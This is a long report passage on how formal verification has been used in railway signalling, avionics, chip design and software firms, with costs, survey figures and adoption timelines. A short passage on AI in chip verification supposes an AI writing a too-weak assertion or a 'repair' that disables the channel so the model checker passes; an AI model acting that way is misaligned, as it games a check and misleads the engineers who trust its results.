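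RATP then joined the national railway and several industrial partners in turning Abrial's next method, B, into a tool that companies could use. In the B method, a developer begins with an abstract specification and rewrites it in stages until it is detailed enough to translate automatically into ordinary code. At each stage the tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the new version to satisfy the previous one. For instance, an abstract version might require that a train never be allowed to enter an occupied section of track. A later version might calculate how far the train can go by scanning the sections ahead, and the developer would have to prove that the scan always stops before an occupied section.

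RATP used B for all the safety-critical software on line 14, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), a paper from the makers of the B tool, reports more than 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of generated Ada. Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada, perhaps because the lines were counted differently.

*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list, reports 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved most of them automatically. Engineers had to guide it through the other 8.1%, or about 2,250 obligations, which took them 7.1 person-months, about half an hour for each. In another post to the list, *Scalability of Formal Methods*, Mentre (2014) says that engineers left no obligations unproved, and that 3.3% to 8.1% needed human guidance in the B railway projects under discussion.

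These figures understate the effort that proof required, because the 7.1 person-months covers only the guided proofs. It excludes the work of writing 110,000 lines of B in a form that the tool could mostly prove automatically, which probably took far longer. The figure therefore can't be used as the numerator of an effort ratio.

According to the tool's makers, nobody has found a bug in the proved software since the proofs were finished, either in testing or in service. In *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), CLEARSY claims more than 25 years of reliability, but it sells the tool and so has an interest in the claim. It also quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time", which is slightly weaker than saying it had no bugs. Still, a serious fault on a busy driverless line would have been hard to hide for 25 years.

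The proofs covered only the safety-critical functions. Railway proofs in B can also rest on assumptions about the track layout that need separate checks. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes a system that Siemens built for San Juan, with about 300 such assumptions. The usual tool ran out of memory on about 80 of them, so engineers spent about a person-month checking those by hand and found faults. A different tool, ProB, later found exactly the same faults in a few minutes. Siemens has to repeat the check whenever the track changes.

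RATP also tried B on interlockings, the systems that prevent trains from being given conflicting routes. But the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew, and no supplier was using it for that purpose, so RATP turned to model checking. Since 2010 it has also run its own proofs on suppliers' software. Bonvoisin says these proofs can run alongside testing, which shortens projects.

### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

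Aircraft makers already had to test their software extensively before approval, so they cared whether a proof could replace any of the tests. Under DO-178B, the older standard for airborne software, it was hard to get certification credit for a proof. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes a user's complaint that how to take a formal proof through certification was poorly documented. A company that paid for a proof could therefore still have to pay for all the tests.

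RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, set out how to claim that credit. The credit can greatly affect costs. If unit tests for a program take 10 person-months and a proof takes 8, the proof adds 8 person-months when the company has to do both, but saves 2 when it replaces the tests.

There is little public evidence of actual savings. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation successfully used formal verification as a "cost-effective alternative to testing". The writers worked for those two companies, a French research institute and two software firms, one of which sells verification tools. Outsiders can't turn their judgement into a percentage saving. But Airbus went on to extend these methods to more of its software, which it probably wouldn't have done if they had been losing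 money. By 2018 its engineers were combining proof with static analysis and testing, and completely formal development was still impractical for most avionics software.

Replacing tests with proofs also creates extra work. A test runs the compiled program, but a proof about source code assumes that the compiler is correct. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, DO-333 adds four objectives when proof replaces unit tests, and a mix of verification and reviews can meet them.

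It took years to work out how to apply the guidance. NASA expected companies and regulators to need more help, so in 2012 it awarded Boeing and Rockwell Collins the study that led to *DO-333 Case Studies*. Nine years after DO-333, *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), from the aviation software standards forum FAS, was still explaining how to claim credit for compiled code. The first credit earned with the help of CompCert came in 2026, more than 14 years after DO-333.

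### Why line 14 opened and the VAX kernel never shipped

The difficulty of the proof does not explain why Paris succeeded and Digital gave up, because Line 14's developers proved their software down to the code, whereas A1 required proof only of the design. Better tools in the 1990s must have helped, but the projects also differed in their buyers and in when they did the formal work.

| System | Formal work | Buyer | Result |
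|---|---|---|---|
| VAX security kernel | Alongside the code, but loosely connected to it | Open market | Cancelled after nine years |
| Blacker | Closely integrated with the code | US Defense Data Network | A1 rating after seven years |
| SACEM | After the code | One operator | Faults corrected; opened in 1989 |
| Darlington | After the code | One owner | Licensed in 1990; redesign required |
| Line 14 | Code derived from the specification | One operator | Opened in 1998; no reported bugs |

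All four projects with a committed buyer finished, including the two that left the formal work until last. Doing that work late seems to have affected cost and maintenance more than whether the system went into use. But five well-known systems can't establish a rule, and military projects that failed despite having a committed buyer may be less well documented.

Proof during design avoids a problem that A1 developers knew well, in which the code diverges from its formal specification. On an early military network, one team wrote the specification while another wrote the code. The programmers finished first and departed from the agreed design, so the specifiers ended up working backwards from the code. The Blacker developers avoided a repeat by teaching the programmers formal notation and having the formal team review the design documents and code. The B method prevents this kind of divergence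 by deriving the code from the specification.

Stable requirements mattered too. Line 14's software was still at version 1.0 in 2009, eleven years after the line opened. The maker of an operating system could easily be three or four versions ahead by the time an evaluation ended. A five-year wait is tolerable for software that will run for decades, but it can take up most of a commercial product's useful life.

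### No mandate without maturity, no market without a mandate

seL4 (2026), in the programme for its annual summit, describes a deadlock in certification. Companies won't invest in making formal verification mature until there is a market for it. The market won't develop until authorities require it, and authorities won't require an immature technology.

The Orange Book complicates this account. The US government defined a class that required proof and approved tools for the purpose, but no large market followed because its own buyers would not insist on the result. A mandate helps only if someone enforces it. RATP avoided the deadlock without a law because it was the customer, helped to develop the tool and had its own staff assess safety. European railway standards highly recommend formal methods for the most critical software but do not make them compulsory.

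Martin Dehnel-Wild, whose company Kry10 sells an operating system based on seL4, was due to moderate the summit's panel on the deadlock. He gives a different explanation in the abstract of his own talk. He thinks the remaining obstacles are largely self-inflicted, and blames a history of over-promising and tools that are painful to use. Both explanations can be true, since poor tools give authorities a good reason to wait.

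The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may offer a way forward. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and applies in full from December 2027. European standards bodies are writing 41 standards for it, and authorities will presume a product complies with the Act if it follows the relevant standard.

The draft standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, did not originally mention formal verification. In another abstract in the seL4 programme, Andronick points out that this would have penalised verified products, because their makers would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a source-code scan for memory errors. Andronick, whose company Proofcraft sells verification, submitted three additions under which formal verification is used to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafters accepted all three. The standard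 was still being finalised when she wrote, and nobody had asked for changes to her additions.

The additions probably won't require a proof for every operating system, since almost none could then be sold in Europe. They look more like DO-333, which gives a company credit for a proof it chooses to produce. That would be a weaker incentive than a mandate, but a proof could replace other work. For seL4, the benefit would presumably depend on which proofs exist for the configuration a product uses.

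## Verification effort in chip design

Chip makers have a strong reason to finish checking before release, even when no regulator requires it. A software firm can send out a fix overnight, but a chip firm that finds an error in finished silicon usually has to change the design and manufacture it again (a respin). *The role of occam in the design of the IMS T800* (Shepherd, 1988) estimated that redesigning part of a chip could delay its launch by two or three months, and that several rounds could make it obsolete before it reached the market. Circuits also suit automatic proof better than most software does. A circuit has a fixed number of bits, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and a tool can in principle settle any question about what the circuit does. Assurance should therefore be more likely to keep up with capability in hardware than elsewhere.

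### How the tools check an adder and an arbiter

Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a circuit always give the same outputs. Chip makers use it when they rewrite a design, for instance after a tool turns the engineers' source code into logic gates. A full adder, for example, adds three bits a, b and c in one column of a binary sum. Its carry output should be 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1. A designer might write the carry in the first form below, and an optimising tool might replace it with the second.

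```
(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)
(a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))
```

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The second form saves gates because the adder already computes a XOR b for the sum. To compare the two forms, the checker feeds both outputs into another XOR gate and looks for inputs that make that gate output 1. None of the eight possible input combinations does, so the two forms are equivalent.

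A 64-bit adder has 129 input bits, including the first carry, so it has about 7 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible inputs. The checker can avoid trying them all by working column by column. Once it has proved that both versions produce the same carry out of the first column, it can treat that carry as a shared input to the second. With eight cases per column, the 64 columns require 512 cases in total. This method works only if the two versions have matching internal wires, as they usually do when a tool derived one from the other.

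Without matching wires, the checker can compare the circuits' decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests the input bits one at a time, in a fixed order, and ends at the output. If the software merges identical parts and drops tests that make no difference, two circuits with the same behaviour always get the same diagram. The size of the diagram can depend enormously on the order of the tests. For the final carry of a 64-bit adder, a diagram that goes column by column only has to keep track of the current carry, and needs about 190 nodes. One that tests all of the first number before any of the second has to keep track of the whole first number, and needs more than 10<sup>19</sup> nodes.

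Symbolic simulation often uses the same diagrams. An ordinary simulator feeds 0s and 1s into a circuit, while a symbolic one can also feed in variables. One run of the full adder with inputs a, b and c gives formulas for the sum and carry that cover all eight cases. Engineers can also mark a signal as unknown where its value shouldn't matter. For example, an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is.

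An adder's output depends only on its current inputs. Engineers need model checking for circuits with memory, whose outputs can also depend on earlier inputs. For example, an arbiter might share one data channel among three parts of a chip. Each part has a bit that is 1 when it holds a token, and exactly one part starts with the token. At every clock tick, the token passes to the next part, and a part may use the channel only while it holds the token. The engineer wants to prove that two parts never use the channel at once.

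1. The checker starts with the set of initial token states, which contains only 100.
2. It adds every state that the circuit can reach in one tick, which gives 100 and 010.
3. It does the same again, which adds 001.
4. The next tick leads from 001 back to 100 and adds nothing, so the set now contains every reachable state. None of them has two tokens, so the property always holds.

With 100 parts, each of which may or may not be requesting the channel, the arbiter has about 10<sup>32</sup> reachable states. A symbolic model checker only has to store the condition "exactly one token bit is 1", which takes a decision diagram of about 200 nodes. By 1990 researchers had used decision diagrams to check models with more than 10<sup>20</sup> states.

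Decision diagrams still failed on multipliers, and from the late 1990s SAT solvers, programs for the satisfiability problem, took over much of the work. A solver searches for one set of values that breaks the property, using each failed attempt to rule out others, rather than building a description of everything the circuit can do. In bounded model checking, the tool links, say, 20 copies of the arbiter, one for each tick, and the solver checks whether any inputs lead to two tokens within that time. As a rough guide, decision diagrams could handle designs with a few hundred bits of memory, and SAT-based tools could handle thousands. A clean result covers only those 20 ticks, so proving the property for all time also requires an invariant. In the arbiter, passing a token along never creates a second one, so if there is exactly one at the start, there always will be.

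### The Inmos T800

The British chip maker Inmos gave its T800 processor a unit for arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. *Congratulations to Oxford and INMOS* (Gordon, 1990) relays an account of the project written by Geraint Jones of Oxford University. Inmos developed the unit informally, with months of testing against other companies' chips, while a second team worked from a formal specification.

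Geoff Barrett at Oxford rewrote the international standard for floating-point arithmetic in the Z notation. David Shepherd at Inmos then used a program-transformation tool to show that the unit's microcode, the low-level instructions that drive it, had the same effect as a program that met Barrett's specification. One of Shepherd's examples is a check that a number fits into a 32-bit integer. These run from −2<sup>31</sup> to 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, so −2<sup>31</sup> fits but 2<sup>31</sup> doesn't. According to Shepherd, programmers often forget this case, but anyone deriving the code from the specification has to deal with it.

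The formal team finished first. Jones estimated that this saved a year, and the Queen's Award that Oxford and Inmos shared in 1990 cited a saving of 12 months. The estimate is hard to check because testing has no natural end, so the saving depends on how much testing one considers enough. Shepherd wrote in 1988 that the proof took "far less time" than an "adequate" amount of testing would have. Neither account gives the labour for the proof or the testing, so the T800 is evidence about delay but not about the effort ratio.

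Shepherd's *Hardware verification* (1994), a later message to a mailing list, describes the Oxford proof that overtook the testing as a sketch done by hand. Jones had credited the formal work with finding errors that months of testing missed, but Shepherd recalled that Inmos had given Oxford an old version of its software and that several of the bugs Oxford found were already known. Shepherd's own verification covered the microcode but not everything that happened to it afterwards. A translation tool mistranslated one microinstruction, and a tester who wanted more informative names garbled the "greater than" instruction, so that it gave the opposite answer when both numbers had the same sign.

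### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided faster than its predecessor by working out two bits of the answer at each step. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that the chip looked up each digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries, using only the first few bits of the numbers. A slightly wrong digit did no harm because later digits could be negative and correct it. In decimal, if the first digit of 29 comes out as 3, the second can be −1, since 30 − 1 = 29. But the Pentium couldn't recover from a 0 where the digit should have been 2, and five entries in its table held 0 instead of 2.

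Intel attributed the five missing entries to a script error. The article reports that the transistors of a faulty chip, read under a microscope, showed 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, which pointed to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

Intel's testers noticed the problem in May 1994, after the chip went on sale, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October a number theorist, Professor Nicely, found that three Pentium computers gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of ridicule, and after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel (1994) announced on 20 December that any concerned owner could have a replacement. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and written-off processors.

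Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, so a billion random tests would have had only about a one in ten chance of finding it. Shepherd thought Intel would have found it very quickly with tests that exercised every table entry, as Inmos's production tests did. That may be optimistic, since divisions rarely reach the five bad entries. Trying to prove that the table satisfied the mathematical bounds would have found all five at once.

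### Intel's Core i7

Intel has focused on verifying arithmetic since the Pentium bug, according to two of its engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). The work began as a research project on the Pentium Pro. For the Core i7, Intel made proof the main way of checking an entire section of the processor. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) describe how they did this in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*.

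The section was the execution cluster, which carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks each program instruction. Some take two 80-bit numbers, which have 2<sup>160</sup> possible combinations. The team verified most of the microinstructions directly by symbolic simulation, but had to split multiplication and division into stages. For the control logic, they wrote an invariant with about 800 parts, partly because the chip switches off idle circuits to save power and they had to prove that this never disturbed anything.

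The proof work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people at a time. Kaivola and colleagues judged that a typical testing team for such a cluster was about the same size or slightly smaller, so proof added little or no labour compared with conventional testing. That comparison is more useful than the ratio of verification to design effort, which is unknown because they don't say how much labour went into designing the cluster. The 20 person-years exclude the methods and reusable code that the team inherited from earlier processors, so a company starting from nothing would have needed more.

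Intel used simulation for early checks and some stress testing, but dropped the usual random tests aimed at coverage goals. The team had verified all the calculations and control logic by the time the design first went to the factory, and finished most of the remaining proofs before the chip reached production quality. Three bugs got into the first silicon, the fewest for any cluster of the processor. Full-chip testing caught two others that the formal work had missed. Three of the five bugs were due to incorrect specifications, and the other two were due to late proof work.

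Intel had previously used proof in addition to testing, and the benefit had seemed small. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit, so even a laborious proof finds only a few more. Proving part of a cluster didn't let Intel do much less testing, either. Testers trigger every interesting scenario they can think of, hoping to also trigger some they didn't think of. If they skipped the proved scenarios, they would lose some of those accidental hits. Kaivola and colleagues therefore concluded that proof saves labour only when it replaces testing for a whole cluster.

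The Pentium charge may explain why Intel was willing to pay for this work. The Core i7 effort would have cost $5 million at an assumed $250,000 per person-year. Ignoring inflation, it would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of another $475 million charge by just over one percentage point.

*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive verification of this cluster had been standard on virtually all Intel Core processors for two decades. The paper is mainly about a new use of the same tools, which Bar Kama and Kaivola say uncovered previously unknown potential data leaks in the cluster. The older proofs had established a different property, that the cluster computed the right results.

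### What the industry surveys measured

Intel's execution cluster is an unusually favourable case because arithmetic has a clear specification. The best evidence on ordinary chip projects is a survey the Wilson Research Group has carried out roughly every two years since 2007. Siemens EDA designs the questions and analyses the answers, and it has an interest in presenting verification as a growing problem because it sells chip-design and verification tools.

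*2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gives most of the figures below. Siemens EDA's *Part 8* (2022) and *Part 12* (2022) cover the 2022 edition of that study. The 2024 staffing figures come from *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). The newest results come from Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) and *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Engineer counts are averages of the peak number on each project. First-silicon success means the first manufactured version was good enough for production. All the figures are for custom chips, and a dash means these sources give no figure.

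| Year | Design engineers | Verification engineers | Verification engineers per design engineer | Designers' time spent on verification | Project time spent on verification | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 0.9 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 53% | 57% | – |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 47% | 54% | – |
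| 2018 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 46% | 53% | – |
| 2020 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 47% | 56% | 32% |
| 2022 | – | – | About 1 | 49% | – | 24% |
| 2024 | About 12 | Over 14 | About 1.2 | About 50% | – | 14% |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | About half | 5% |

Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* states that demand for verification engineers grew by 6.8% a year from 2007, against about 3% for designers. Verification teams grew by almost 13% a year up to 2014, but by less than 1% a year over the next six years.

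The figures can also be used to estimate the ratio of verification to design effort. In 2020 the average project had 11.4 verification engineers, and its 10.3 designers spent 47% of their time on verification, equivalent to another 4.8 engineers. This gives 16.2 people verifying and 5.5 designing, a ratio of about 3. The same calculation gives 3.4 for 2014 and 3.3 for 2024. Peak team size only approximates labour, but on this evidence verifying a chip has for a decade taken about three times as much work as designing it. Most of that work is simulation and debugging rather than proof.

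Zheng and colleagues repeat a higher estimate, that verification takes 60% to 70% of development cost and schedule. Such numbers deserve some suspicion. Siemens EDA's *Part 3* (2022) explains that the survey doesn't ask directly about effort because respondents would tend to repeat the 70% figure that opens so many articles on verification.

Formal tools have spread, though simulation remains the dominant method. According to Foster's 2020 report, the share of projects using property checking, which includes model checking, was growing by 6.7% a year. The share using automatic formal applications, which each look for one kind of problem and need no specialist skills, was growing by 13.2% a year. At those rates, adoption would double in about 11 and 6 years respectively.

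### Whether the fall in first-silicon success is real

For about twenty years, roughly 30% of projects succeeded with their first silicon. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) takes that stability as a sign that verification improved as fast as designs grew more complex. The rate has since fallen to 5%, which challenges that view, but the sample has also changed.

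Until 2022 the Wilson group recruited from industry lists. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), it switched in 2024 to a commercial provider that screens people for relevant experience, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The samples also shrank, from 1,492 participants in the 2020 edition to 604 in the 2026 edition. Of those 604, 320 worked on custom chips, so a 5% success rate represents about 16 people.

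Even so, the change in recruitment can't explain the whole decline, because only the drop from 24% to 14% spans it. The drop from 32% to 24% happened under the old method, and the drop from 14% to 5% under the new one. If the 2024 and 2026 samples were random, a difference as large as the one between them would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

A change in who designs chips probably explains part of the decline. The 2026 sample had a particularly large number of people working on processors and AI accelerators. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in the 2024 data was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Failures by newcomers are weak evidence about whether experienced teams are falling behind.

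Respins also have causes other than faulty logic. In 2020, 41% of respondents reporting on respins named the tuning of analogue circuits as a cause. In 2026, respondents also reported problems with firmware, power, safety and security. Siemens EDA warns against picking a single cause, and suggests that the range of things to verify may have grown faster than the usual definition of verification.

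A respin also means that checking continued until someone found a problem, not that the product went unchecked, though the chip was late or cost more. About two-thirds of projects ran behind schedule from 2012 to 2022. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the share rose to 75% in the 2024 edition. Bug escapes in FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, are a better measure of what reaches users. In 2020, 83% of FPGA projects had a significant bug escape into production, and Siemens EDA reports that such escapes had risen by 2026.

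### Growing designs or a choice about risk

Design size alone seems to have only a modest effect on the share of labour that goes on verification. In 2020, projects with under a million logic gates had 0.93 verification engineers per designer, and those with over 80 million had 1.08. If chip verification followed the square law seen in seL4, the ratio would have risen at least 80-fold. Large projects probably avoid this by reusing already verified blocks, which Foster gives as the usual reason why some projects spend little time on verification. Bigger designs may still be disproportionately harder to check, which would help explain why verification takes such a large share of labour. The rise in the number of verification engineers before 2014 fits this, as does Foster's remark that some processor projects have five for every designer.

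The other explanation is that firms do as much verification as is profitable. FPGA projects provide a rough test because mistakes in them are cheaper to correct, so firms should verify them less. In 2020, FPGA projects had 0.9 verification engineers per designer and spent 51% of project time on verification, compared with 1.1 and 56% for custom chips. Both differences fit this explanation, though FPGA teams are less than half the size of custom-chip teams, which may account for some of the gap.

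A firm that buys verification in this way will sometimes choose to risk a respin. Suppose a respin costs $10 million, and another $4 million of verification would cut the chance of needing one from 70% to 40%. The extra work would save $3 million on average, which is less than it costs. The first manufactured chips are also very good for testing because they run much faster than simulations. Simulations of the whole Core i7 ran at 2 or 3 clock cycles per second, while the chip itself ran at 2.66 billion. Kaivola and colleagues note that all the simulation Intel ran on a large server farm before manufacture amounted to no more than a few minutes of use on one real processor. A company in a hurry may therefore reasonably send a design to the factory with bugs still in it.

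The stable ratio since 2014 fits this second explanation better. But it doesn't show that assurance is keeping up, because a firm could spend a constant share of project time on checking and still get worse results. Results also held steady up to 2020, which suggests that tools and methods were improving fast enough to handle larger designs. Since then, verification has still taken about half of project time, but results have worsened. If firms still do only as much checking as is profitable, respins must have become cheaper relative to more checking or a later launch. Siemens EDA reported in 2022 that the manufacturing costs of a respin were rising, so the more likely reason would be that launching late now costs more. The surveys don't measure the cost of a late launch, and a real widening of the gap between capability and assurance would produce much the same survey results.

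### AI in chip verification

The 2026 survey was the first in the series with data on AI in verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the 604 respondents used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the first figure overstates the use of language models. Respondents mainly used AI to debug, write tests and analyse coverage. They named integration with existing tools, data quality and trust as the main obstacles, ahead of cost.

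Debugging is a promising target for AI because it took up 41% of verification engineers' time in 2020. If AI halved that, it would free about a fifth of their time. Participants in 2026 reported faster debugging and better productivity, but verification still took about half of project time. That could be because AI also speeds up design, because teams use the time saved to check more, or because the gains are still small.

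Zheng and colleagues reviewed research on language models for hardware verification and found that the models work best when they interpret specifications, search for ideas and run other tools, while simulators and formal engines supply the evidence of correctness. One early system, nl2sva, translates English requirements into assertions, precise statements that a model checker can test against the circuit. It uses the model checker's feedback to improve the assertions, but still needs substantial human review.

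An assertion, like any specification, can fail to capture what the designers intended. The arbiter's assertion that two parts never use the channel at once would also hold for a broken design that never let any part use it. An AI that wrote only that assertion would get a clean result from the model checker, and so would an AI "repair" that disabled the channel. To catch this, someone has to add an assertion that every part that keeps requesting the channel eventually gets it. Zheng and colleagues identify matching what the tools check to what the designers intended as one of the main unsolved problems, along with measuring how much human effort the new methods save.

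## How long formal methods took to reach ordinary engineering

After the Pentium recall, Intel had a good reason to pay for formal proof. Most software firms had no comparable reason, and formal methods reached them slowly. Three dates show how slowly: when researchers published an idea, when a company first used it on a real product, and when its use became routine there. But a long wait is evidence of a lag in verification only if other software technologies spread faster, so these dates need to be compared with theirs.

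### How long other software technologies took

In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published case studies of fourteen software technologies, ranging from Unix to methods of estimating costs. According to Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, their main result was that a technology took an average of 17 years to go from the formulation of the concept to the point where it could spread widely. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest took 23.

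*Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) places formal verification, one of the fourteen technologies, in the fifth of six phases in 1985. In that phase, people outside the original group try a technology out. Structured programming had reached the last phase in 1976, and Unix in 1982. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare had published the basic methods of program proof in 1967 and 1969, so verification had still not reached the last phase 16 to 18 years later. Structured programming came from much the same circle of researchers at about the same time, but programmers could adopt it without learning formal logic.

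The average is a rough measure. Pfleeger points out that Redwine and Riddle used "technology" loosely, mixing ideas, products and government standards. Only six of the fourteen technologies had reached the last phase by 1985, and if the average covers only those six, it understates the typical wait.

### Astrée at Airbus

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. An analyser based on it runs a program on descriptions of values, such as ranges, instead of on the values themselves. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10, a single calculation shows that x + 5 lies between 5 and 15 for every possible x, so the program can safely use x + 5 to pick an entry from a table numbered 0 to 15.

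The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a program divides by x − x + 1, where x is between 0 and 10. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that tracks only ranges gets −9 to 11, which includes 0, so it warns of a division by zero. To remove the alarm, the analyser has to track how the values are related.

Engineers used such an analyser on the Ariane 5 rocket's software after its first flight failed in 1996. Work on Astrée, an analyser from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, began in autumn 2001, according to Feret's *An overview of the ASTRÉE Analyzer* (2013). In November 2003 it proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, with 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the running time as 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC.

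Airbus was using Astrée on the A380 by the end of 2004, but routine use probably came later. In 2007, two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, wrote in *Astrée* that the company "has started introducing" such analysers for some of its avionics software. In a talk that December, Cousot (2007) listed static analysis as still to be built into A350 production. Airbus needed it more as its flight-control software grew, by Cousot's figures, from 20,000 lines on an early model to a million on the A380.

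Astrée reached this scale by proving very little about each program. It rules out faults such as dividing by zero, but a program that steered the aircraft the wrong way could still pass. It also cannot analyze programs that use recursion or request memory while running, as most desktop software does. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even on suitable programs, Airbus engineers had to tune the analysis until no false alarms remained. ANR's *INS*, a page about a successor project, describes software whose parts run asynchronously as a much harder problem.

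Airbus was also using program proof by then. According to Correnson's *From 80% to 99%* (2017), it used a tool called Caveat to replace unit tests in 2005, 36 years after Hoare's paper.

### Microsoft's driver verifier

An operating system controls hardware through programs called drivers, and faulty drivers used to cause many Windows crashes. Around 2000 Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft began SLAM, a model checker for drivers written in C. Microsoft released it to outside developers in 2006 as the Static Driver Verifier, about 25 years after the first papers on model checking.

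A driver has too many states to explore, so SLAM starts with a crude model and adds detail only where needed. For example, one driver must never acquire a lock it already holds. It acquires the lock and records the value of a counter. If a request is waiting, it releases the lock, handles the request and adds 1 to the counter. If the counter has changed, the driver goes back to the start. Otherwise, it releases the lock and stops.

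1. SLAM first ignores all data and tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. In this model the driver can acquire the lock, find no request, go back to the start and acquire it again, which breaks the rule.
2. SLAM then checks whether the real program could do this. It could not, because without a request the counter stays the same and the driver never goes back.
3. SLAM adds one fact to the model, whether the counter has changed, and searches again. The driver now goes back only after releasing the lock, so the rule holds.

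Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues note in *Formal Methods* that SLAM can certify that a program doesn't break a given rule about the order in which it makes certain calls. It doesn't establish that the program does its job, for example that a printer driver prints. Routine use didn't last either. Microsoft left the verifier out of its 2024 driver kit in favour of CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of mistake but doesn't prove that there are none.

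### Infer at Facebook

Infer grew out of separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2001 to reason about the part of memory that a piece of code uses. In 2009 O'Hearn and three colleagues published a way to work out automatically what each function needs from memory. Members of the group founded a company, which Facebook bought in 2013, and by 2014 Infer was checking changes to Facebook's mobile apps.

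Infer is compositional, meaning it analyses each function separately and stores a summary. If a function reads the length of a list, for example, its summary records that the list must exist. When another function passes that function the result of a search that may find nothing, Infer can report the problem from the summary alone. After a code change, Infer only has to reanalyse the functions the change affects, so it can keep up with a code base of millions of lines.

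Facebook gave up the guarantee that a formal proof provides. Its analysis tool, Infer, looks for a few kinds of fault, such as using an object that does not exist, and can miss some of those, so a report that lists no faults does not prove the code has none.

The timing of Infer's reports strongly affected whether developers fixed the faults. Facebook's engineers later wrote that developers fixed almost none when given lists of faults in existing code, but about 70% when the same analysis reported faults in a change they were still working on.

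### Specification and proof at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services began using TLA<sup>+</sup> in 2011, 17 years after Leslie Lamport published the logic behind it in 1994. They wrote a specification of how a system's parts should interact and had a model checker explore small versions of the system. In one database they found a fault that could lose data and that design reviews and testing had missed. The shortest way to trigger it took 35 steps. By about 2014, teams had used the method on ten large systems. Most engineers learned enough to be useful within two or three weeks.

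What they had checked was the design. Programmers still wrote the code by hand, and nothing proved that it followed the specification.

AWS later applied proof to authorisation, which determines whether a user may do what they ask. For Cedar, an authorisation language released in 2023, AWS proved properties of a model and then compared the production code with the model on many random inputs. For the engine that authorises about a billion requests a second across AWS, a team spent four years rewriting the engine in Dafny and proving the code itself against a specification. The new version entered service in 2024 and ran three times as fast as the old one. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that proof made AWS engineers confident enough to attempt optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky, which probably explains the speedup.

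### Verified cryptography in browsers

In November 2017 Firefox shipped cryptographic code from HACL\*, a verified library that later became part of EverCrypt. Chrome followed in 2018 with arithmetic routines that a tool from MIT had generated along with their proofs. Adoption was quick because these routines are small, have exact mathematical definitions and can replace an unverified routine without affecting the rest of the browser. But A Strange Attractor reports that the style of the generated code was an obstacle at Firefox.

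The same group of researchers had less success with miTLS, a verified version of the whole protocol that browsers use for secure connections. It took ten years to develop, but few people use it. Applications written for OpenSSL, the usual library, would need rewriting to work with it. Chrome has about 50 million lines of code, so the verified routines are a tiny share of what its users run.

### Whether verification was slower

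The table gives approximate years. "Routine" means that an organisation had made the method a normal part of developing at least one product.

| Method and user | Idea published | Work on tool began | First use there | Routine use | Years from idea to routine use | Years from tool to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrée, Airbus | 1977 | 2001 | 2003 | 2007 | 30 | 6 |
| Driver verifier, Microsoft | 1981 | 2000 | 2002 | 2006 | 25 | 6 |
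| Infer, Facebook | 2001 | 2009 | 2014 | 2014 | 13 | 5 |
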